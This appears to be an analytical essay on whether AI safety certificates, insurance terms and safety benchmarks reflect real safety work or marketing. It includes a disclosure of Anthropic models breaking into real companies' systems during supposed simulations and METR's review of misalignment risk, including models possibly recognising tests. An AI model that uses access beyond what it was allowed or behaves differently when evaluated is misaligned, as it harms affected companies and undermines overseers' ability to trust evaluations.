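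Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) described how a good seller can prove its quality by doing something that a bad seller would find too difficult or expensive. His example was education, which employers can use to identify able workers if less able ones find it harder to complete.

A safety certificate could work in the same way. Suppose it brings any vendor that holds one $100,000 of extra profit:

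| | Careful vendor | Careless vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the auditor tests the agents | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Gain or loss from buying the certificate | +$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Cost if the auditor only reads documents | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Gain or loss from buying the certificate | +$50,000 | +$40,000 |

If the auditor tests the agents, only the careful vendor buys the certificate, so the bank can trust it as a sign of care. If the auditor only reads documents, both vendors buy it, and the bank can't use it to tell which one is careful. A sensible bank would then stop paying extra for it. But if the bank's procurement team rejects any vendor without a certificate, the two vendors will keep spending a combined $110,000 on certificates.

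However, it isn't always a bad sign when every vendor has a certificate. Suppose the careless vendor would spend $100,000 of its $150,000 certification cost on tests it had never run and on fixing the faults they revealed. If larger contracts raised the reward to $160,000, the vendor would get certified and become careful in the process. Buyers could no longer use the certificate to tell which vendor was better, but the careless vendor would have done real testing to get it. If the $150,000 went to consultants who write policies, the same reward would pay for policies instead of testing.

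### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, not how a particular model behaves. The December 2023 standard includes controls on policies, roles, impact assessments, data, and relations with suppliers. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that a certificate doesn't automatically mean a company complies with the EU's AI Act.

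According to KPMG (2026), auditors first examine the company's documentation and then check whether the company has put it into practice. They return for smaller audits in the second and third years, and the company needs a full new audit in the fourth. These audits could therefore catch a vendor that wrote a policy and ignored it, so the real certificate falls somewhere between the two in the example.

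Its weakness is that the company largely decides what counts as good enough. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares four AI standards and frameworks and finds that ISO/IEC 42001 requires reliability testing but sets no benchmarks, and never mentions hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. The bank's vendor could test its agents on 50 easy complaints and set a pass mark of 80 percent. An auditor might well object, but couldn't cite a number in the standard that the vendor had failed to meet.

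By contrast, a vendor can be certified under a newer standard, AIUC-1, only if its AI system reaches set scores in quarterly tests. AIUC-1 does well in a comparison by Trout and colleagues, which is unsurprising because, as they disclose, their lead author works for the company that maintains it. They also admit that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than ISO/IEC 42001, and that its requirements keep changing.

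Buyers also need to check which products a certificate covers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate for four services in November 2024. AWS passed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings, but a customer using any other AWS service can't assume the certificate covers it.

The vendor pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. ISO/IEC 42006, a set of rules for certifiers (ISO, 2025), addresses part of this conflict. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the rules. Certifiers may not advise their certification clients on AI management, and their auditors must understand AI. Certifiers must also carry insurance or something similar, but the rules state that this "is not product liability". If a certified vendor's agents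 refund the wrong people, the bank shouldn't count on the certifier to pay.

SOC 2 reports are the closest equivalent in security. An accounting firm examines a company's controls over customer data, such as how quickly it removes a former employee's access. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. An ISO certificate usually gives only the scope and dates, so the bank would learn more from a Type 2 report unless the vendor also shared its ISO audit findings. But a vendor could get a SOC 2 report with no failures for protecting customers' records even if its agents refunded the wrong customers.

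Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies often use SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough guide to whether a vendor is well run. That is reasonable as long as the agencies don't also treat these documents as evidence about bias or accuracy.

### Why vendors get certified

Over a third of organisations in the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey cited ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence, but that doesn't show how many got certified or why. *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on adoption as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025.

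Most accounts of companies' motives come from firms that sell certificates or advice. A-LIGN's *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* argues that certification is a revenue decision and that a company's head of sales should have the final say. A-LIGN expects demand for ISO/IEC 42001 among buyers to grow as it did for SOC 2 Type 2 reports, but faster. BSI, another certifier, promises a stronger position in tenders, although it also mentions lower risk. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* argues similarly and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce among the certified companies.

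These firms have an interest in exaggerating the demand. Still, they know what persuades their customers, and they evidently think the prospect of winning contracts does. KPMG Canada (2026) gave somewhat different reasons for getting its own certificate. It said that business leaders, boards and regulators increasingly ask how companies govern AI, and that the process gave it experience to share with clients. Because the firm advises on AI governance, this is partly a sales motive too.

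### Insurers' exclusions and conditions

Insurers can also create demand for testing, because they lose money when a policy covers harm caused by a customer's AI. Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover losses that nobody had priced. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this "silent AI" and says it worries insurers because one badly calibrated inspection system can let through thousands of identical faulty products before anyone notices, and because insurers have few past claims from which to estimate the cost.

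In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one stops a company's general liability policy from covering bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) also describes the insurer Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. According to Trout and colleagues, American regulators have approved over 80 percent of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed.

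Approval doesn't mean that insurers use the forms. In July, Verisk's vice president of liability didn't know how many had adopted its exclusions. An insurer that excludes AI may lose customers to one that covers it for a higher premium. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites research by the broker Willis that found a sharp move to explicit wording, but the research covers only professional liability.

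Verisk's exclusions probably matter little for the bank's main risk, since a wrongful refund is neither an injury nor property damage. Exclusions in professional liability or cyber policies could matter more, for example if the agents revealed one customer's balance to another.

An exclusion can encourage testing even if the insurer never asks for any. Suppose $100,000 of testing would prevent $150,000 of expected losses. If the bank's insurer covers those losses and charges the same premium either way, testing leaves the bank $100,000 worse off. With an exclusion, the bank bears the losses itself, so testing leaves it $50,000 better off. But a broad exclusion may leave companies unsure what they are still covered for. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warning of "real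 confusion and uncertainty". Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it would prefer narrower exclusions, but the warning is plausible.

Insurers that do cover AI could make testing a condition of coverage. Trout and colleagues want them to base premiums on how often a system fails, how much each failure costs and how heavily the customer uses it. Tests can help estimate the first two while past claims are scarce. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to request test logs and records of near misses, and to reward customers who let outsiders try to break their systems. They warn against relying on questionnaires, which customers often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose.

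This is mostly a proposal. Insurers already sell dedicated AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, but Trout and colleagues describe the market as early and inconsistent. They cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The gap suggests many underwriters haven't looked closely, although the surveys covered different groups and "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature".

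Insurance discounts may not pay for much testing either. Cyber insurers offer up to 25 percent off to customers with excellent security. At that rate, the discount would cover a $300,000 testing programme only if the bank's premium was at least $1.2 million. Insurers may have more influence by refusing cover, particularly where customers insist that a vendor be insured. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that clearer rules on who bears AI losses would lead businesses to prefer audited models, and so push laboratories to pay for audits. It acknowledges that this depends on the audits being informative.

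### The case that demands raise the floor

Even a weak requirement can improve the worst vendors. A company that has never kept a list of its AI systems, or made anyone responsible for them, has to do both before it can pass a serious audit. TVS SCS UK's work on ISO/IEC 42001 included monitoring, staff interviews and documented checks that its assistant worked. The company might have done some of this anyway, and *TVS Sidekick* is largely an account of its own project, but the example shows that the standard can lead to work on an actual AI system.

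*CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, in logistics and in clinics, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted ISO/IEC 42001. Reputation and trust are weak evidence of safety, because a company would gain both from any certificate its customers believed in.

In the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey, a quarter of respondents said that responsible AI policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, up from 17 percent a year earlier. But only 8 percent of organisations reported any incidents in either year, so many of those respondents seem to have had few incidents to reduce, or none that they knew about.

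The best precedent is electrical safety. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because faulty electrical equipment was causing fires. It tests products against published standards, and shops and insurers came to expect its mark even where no law required it. Demand from insurers and buyers therefore paid for product testing and for a lasting organisation to do it. AI assurance firms could develop in the same way, and Britain alone already has hundreds of them. But ISO/IEC 42001 auditors examine the company rather than its products. And unlike a toaster, the model inside a bank's agents can change after it is tested, because an AI laboratory can update it overnight.

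### The case that demands reward paperwork

A certificate can identify careful vendors only if it costs careless ones more. The cost of ISO/IEC 42001 certification probably depends at least as much on how much bureaucracy a company already has as on how careful it is. The standard shares its structure with ISO/IEC 27001, an older one for information security, and TVS SCS UK began by matching the new requirements to systems it already ran. A large vendor with a compliance department can do the same cheaply, even if it barely tests its AI. A careful start-up with eight employees may have to hire a consultant. If the bank accepts only certified vendors, it could exclude the start-up and buy worse agents from the large vendor.

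Vendors can also give weak answers without being penalised. The coalition of governments behind the AI FactSheet mainly checks that forms are complete, so a vendor that writes "high accuracy" can pass as easily as one that describes its tests and the failures they found. The honest vendor may even do worse, since a buyer who reads both forms will see faults in only one product. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the forms were still useful for starting a conversation, because a vague answer gives the buyer something to ask about. This works only if the buyer has someone with the time and knowledge to ask.

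The paperwork argument has better evidence about what buyers receive than about what vendors do. A vendor that leaves its results off a public form may still have tested its product thoroughly. To find out, researchers would need to compare certified and uncertified vendors' systems on the same tests, then check whether vendors' systems improved after certification.

The bank could run a small version of that comparison during its purchase by giving every shortlisted vendor the same 1,000 old disputes, hiding the correct outcomes, and paying each vendor $10,000 for its time. A careless vendor couldn't do well by improving its documents, and the bank would find out whether the certified vendors' agents made fewer mistakes. If the bank also required the winner to repeat the test whenever the underlying model changed, its demand would pay for testing after the sale as well.

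## When is AI safety only a marketing claim?

An AI company can raise its model's score on a safety test without doing any safety work, because some of these tests mostly measure how capable a model is. A company can also publish principles that its engineers never read, or sell its employees' manual work as AI. Critics call all of these "washing", after greenwashing. A buyer needs different evidence to detect each kind.

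### Three kinds of washing

| Term | What the company exaggerates | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI washing | Its use of AI, or the quality of its AI | A vendor's "AI agents" are mostly employees settling disputes by hand | Records of who made each decision |
| Ethics washing | How much its principles affect its work | A vendor publishes AI principles that have never changed a product | Asking which launches it delayed or dropped |
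| Safetywashing | How much safety work it has done | A vendor switches to a more capable model and advertises the higher score as safety progress | Comparing the score with those of equally capable models |

The comparison with greenwashing comes from *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022). An oil company greenwashes, for example, when it spends little on a butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Safetywashing*, used the word more narrowly, as the table does, to mean presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

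A commenter on *Beware safety washing* objects that safetywashing is harder to judge than greenwashing, because anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. A company that trains its chatbot not to insult people may sincerely consider that safety work, and it may be right. The objection is weaker when a company makes a factual claim, such as that outsiders tested its model before release.

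The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why an organisation might adopt a policy and then not follow it. Organisations need to look legitimate to the people who fund and regulate them, so they adopt the departments and procedures those people expect. If the procedures get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps them on paper and lets employees carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They added that decoupled organisations avoid close inspection and judge themselves by easier measures, as when a hospital counts the patients it treats instead of those it cures.

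Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. A board can approve an AI policy in good faith while engineers with a launch in three weeks skip the test it requires. The many organisations that only partly follow their AI policies fit this description, although some may still be putting them into practice.

### What American regulators have punished

American regulators have mostly pursued AI washing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices what they tell customers. These are some of the better-known cases:

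| Company | Claim | What the regulator alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to help pick investments | It didn't have that ability | $225,000 penalty |
| Presto (SEC, 2025) | Its voice AI removed the need for staff to take restaurant orders | Most orders needed human help | Order to stop, no penalty |
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It never tested whether the AI was as good as a lawyer | $193,000 payment |
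| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98 percent accurate | It was 53 percent accurate on general text | Must have evidence for such claims |
| IntelliVision (FTC, 2024) | Its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias | It lacked the evidence | Must test before making such claims |

All five companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Only IntelliVision's case concerns something many people would call AI safety. None of the cases is about whether a laboratory tested a model for dangerous abilities, or how good the tests were.

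One likely reason is that safety claims are vague. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. The FTC could check Workado's 98 percent figure, but it would struggle to disprove a promise to "develop AI responsibly". This gives companies a reason to stay vague, because a vendor that publishes a number takes on a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids.

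Researchers can look for AI washing in many companies at once by comparing what they say with whom they employ. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, 2024) measured companies' investment in AI from CVs and job advertisements. A company that mentions AI 50 times in its annual report but employs nobody who can build or run it deserves suspicion, unless it buys its AI from a supplier. The comparison would work less well for AI safety, because many people who do safety work have job titles in security or compliance.

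### Safety scores that track capability

Ren and colleagues tested how closely safety scores follow general capability. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and combined them into a single capability score for each model. They weighted the tests to separate the models as much as possible, and the combined score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models.

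Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. With *n* models, and *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation (when there are no ties) is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose two lists rank five models in the same order, except that the third and fourth are swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 0.9, or 90 percent. The correlation can range from −100 percent for opposite rankings to 100 percent for identical ones.

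| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to get around its safeguards | −43% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
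| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 68 percent on average, so the first three safety tests tracked general capability more closely than the capability tests typically tracked each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks closely track general capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model.

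The last three rows show the opposite. More capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge of biological weapons, so a company can't assume that a more capable model is safer. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, though, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

A test that tracks capability can still be useful. The bank buying agents to handle disputed payments wants correct answers, whether they come from safety research or from a larger model. The vendor misleads the bank only if it presents the improvement as evidence of safety work. The correlations also cover only models available by mid-2024.

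Whether a test measures safety can depend on the formula used to score it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration and found that the Brier score had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a 20 percent correlation. A company that reports a better Brier score may therefore only have built a more accurate model.

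Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. A company could therefore run several bias tests and publish the most flattering result. The researchers also found that the accuracy score from BBQ, a popular bias test, tracks reasoning more closely than other bias tests. That score is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, although Ren and colleagues had criticised a similar use of BBQ two years earlier.

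Some scores reward models that show no judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents' actions are safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its "unsafe" verdicts are right. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores:

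$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

A program that labels every record unsafe would block every refund if a bank used it to screen them. It still gets an F1 score of 0.69 on R-Judge, because 52.7 percent of the records there are unsafe, and that score beats five of the 21 models tested.

A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another benchmark, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, the best score, 0.89, was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on a science test. It may have refused the harmful tasks or tried them and failed; AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish the two. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless.

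Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81 percent test only for risks that researchers already know about, and 79 percent reduce safety to a pass rate. A pass rate ignores how often users make each kind of request. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those about sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on the second. But sexual content is also over 100 times as common in real conversations. Multiplying the failure rate by how common the topic is, as Yu and colleagues recommend, makes the gap about 800-fold. (They print a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't match their own formula.)

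### "Too dangerous to release"

Companies can also advertise by calling their products dangerous. A model that could break into a bank sounds capable of a lot of other work, and the warning gets more press coverage than a claim about productivity. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Marché Arends argues that talk of catastrophe feeds investors' fear of missing out. Jascha Bareis, a political scientist, adds that critics who attack such claims also help to spread them. *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies* (Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), which Bareis co-wrote, goes further and describes hype as shaping which futures people consider possible and fundable. A warning that helps a company in these ways can still be accurate.

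Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent case for testing such a warning. In March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune had obtained an unpublished Anthropic post that described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the limit was meant to reduce the risks of broad access.

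Some critics accused Anthropic of leading the press to exaggerate the abilities of its model Mythos Preview. The charge was partly aimed at an explainer video by Wiblin, who responded in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and put the chance that the abilities had been overstated at 50/50. Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe.

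In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates two skills that attackers need, finding software flaws and exploiting them. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty ranges from 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is a real jump. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview. Those two were about as good as each other, but Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version. Some of the benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

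The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so companies were also searching much harder. If a company finds three times as many flaws after spending ten times as much, the new model could be worse value than the old one. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

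Epoch AI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", which seems right for exploitation. Some of its evidence comes from Anthropic and its partners, but the UK government's AI Security Institute also found rapid progress. It had estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. This supports Anthropic's warning but makes the claim that Mythos Preview is "far ahead of any other" model harder to defend, since a rival's model also beat the trend.

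The restriction did some good if partners fixed serious flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The number of flaws found isn't enough to establish that benefit, because we still wouldn't know how many of them attackers would have discovered and used.

### Four tests of substance

Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can check what it did. Four tests help to separate safety work from a marketing claim:

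- **Cost.** Did the company give up money, time or computing power that it could have used for something else?
- **Power to delay.** Can someone responsible for safety hold up a launch, and has anyone ever done so?
- **Outside access.** Could people whom the company doesn't control examine the system, or did they only read its description?
- **Unfavourable results.** Has the company published findings that make it or its product look bad?

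A company can partly fake each of these. It can present a delay caused by a chip shortage as caution, or publish a minor embarrassment to look honest. Passing all four also doesn't make an AI system safe, because a company can spend heavily on the wrong tests. But a company that fails all four has given outsiders little reason to believe its safety claims.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made much the same case for his company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, listing choices that cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively and not selling to companies based in China. Calvin's own list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that drops its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show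 that the risks are acceptable. Amodei defends that change as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

Both lists can be accurate. They show why the cost test has to account for a company's size, since a sacrifice that would ruin a start-up may hardly affect a company that can sign deals for $500 billion.

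Anthropic does fairly well at publishing unfavourable results. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic disclosed three of them in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It then admitted that the search had missed some transcripts, widened it to about 481 million, and found nothing worse than the four. But a company can publish a bad result and still interpret it favourably. Calvin points out that Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence that its models had bad goals. Anthropic later retreated from that letter.

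### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as part two of Amodei's September call for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

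A six-week delay is long for a company whose American rivals are, by his account, rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. But it may hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the researchers can use what they learn when training starts.

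Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The group that produced it wants a much longer pause, so it has some reason to find voluntary steps inadequate. But the group viewed another of Anthropic's measures more favorably, an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model for AI research. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic continues it through the coming period of rapid progress.

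The small estimate doesn't show that the delay was only for publicity. Anthropic said it was buying time to improve security and alignment, and six weeks could be enough to fix a serious weakness in how it protects its model weights. The estimate would count against a claim that the delay slows the whole field.

On the tests of substance, the delay has a plausible cost, though Anthropic hasn't put a figure on it. The delay also shows that somebody at the company can hold up training for safety reasons. But the same managers can shorten or skip the next delay, since Anthropic no longer has the rule that Calvin wanted it to keep. Amodei's statement also includes the unflattering admission that the company's alignment and security in November weren't good enough for the next model.

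Outsiders still can't tell what the higher standard is. If Anthropic published the standard and then postponed training until February because it hadn't met it, the delay would look much more like a safety decision. If training simply starts in January, the delay could have been an ordinary schedule change that was explained as a safety decision.

### What METR could see and publish

Outside evaluators could answer some of these questions with enough access. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models was low. The report lists several limitations, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own AI model.

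METR published its first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. It covered the risk that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

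A company that wanted only good publicity would hardly have welcomed that review. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part of it, and METR says Anthropic removed nothing. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they checked the company's argument more than its systems.

METR's access has since improved. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors, and that it could not veto their published risk analysis. On 5 November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

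Even with better access, METR couldn't show readers everything it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. That motive is reasonable, and arguably about safety too, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it.

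*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has admitted that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. He wrote this in September, and METR's later criticism of Anthropic suggests that the ties haven't silenced it. But he is still right that METR lacks authority. A bank regulator can order a bank to stop doing something dangerous, and the bank can't dismiss it. METR can only publish, and Anthropic decides how much of the evidence readers see.

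### When good marketing is true

Amodei openly hopes that safety will attract people to Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers, so other companies copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is his own account, and he gives no figures. If he is right, Anthropic's safety work has to be good marketing, because rivals would have little commercial reason to copy practices that attracted nobody.

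The argument works only if recruits and customers respond to the work itself and not just to the announcement. Suppose the vendor selling agents to the bank can spend $300,000 on serious testing, or $10,000 on a brochure claiming that it did. Customers who believe the claim bring in $400,000 of extra profit, so honest testing leaves the vendor $100,000 better off. If customers catch a false claim with probability *p*, and the vendor then loses the extra profit plus $600,000 from existing customers, the brochure earns on average:

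$$400{,}000(1-p) - 600{,}000p - 10{,}000 = 390{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000p$$

If nobody checks, a vendor that advertises safety without testing for it earns $390,000, almost four times as much as it would by testing. Testing earns more once customers catch more than 29 percent of false claims. The vendor wants the same contracts either way, and may use the same sentence in its advertising.
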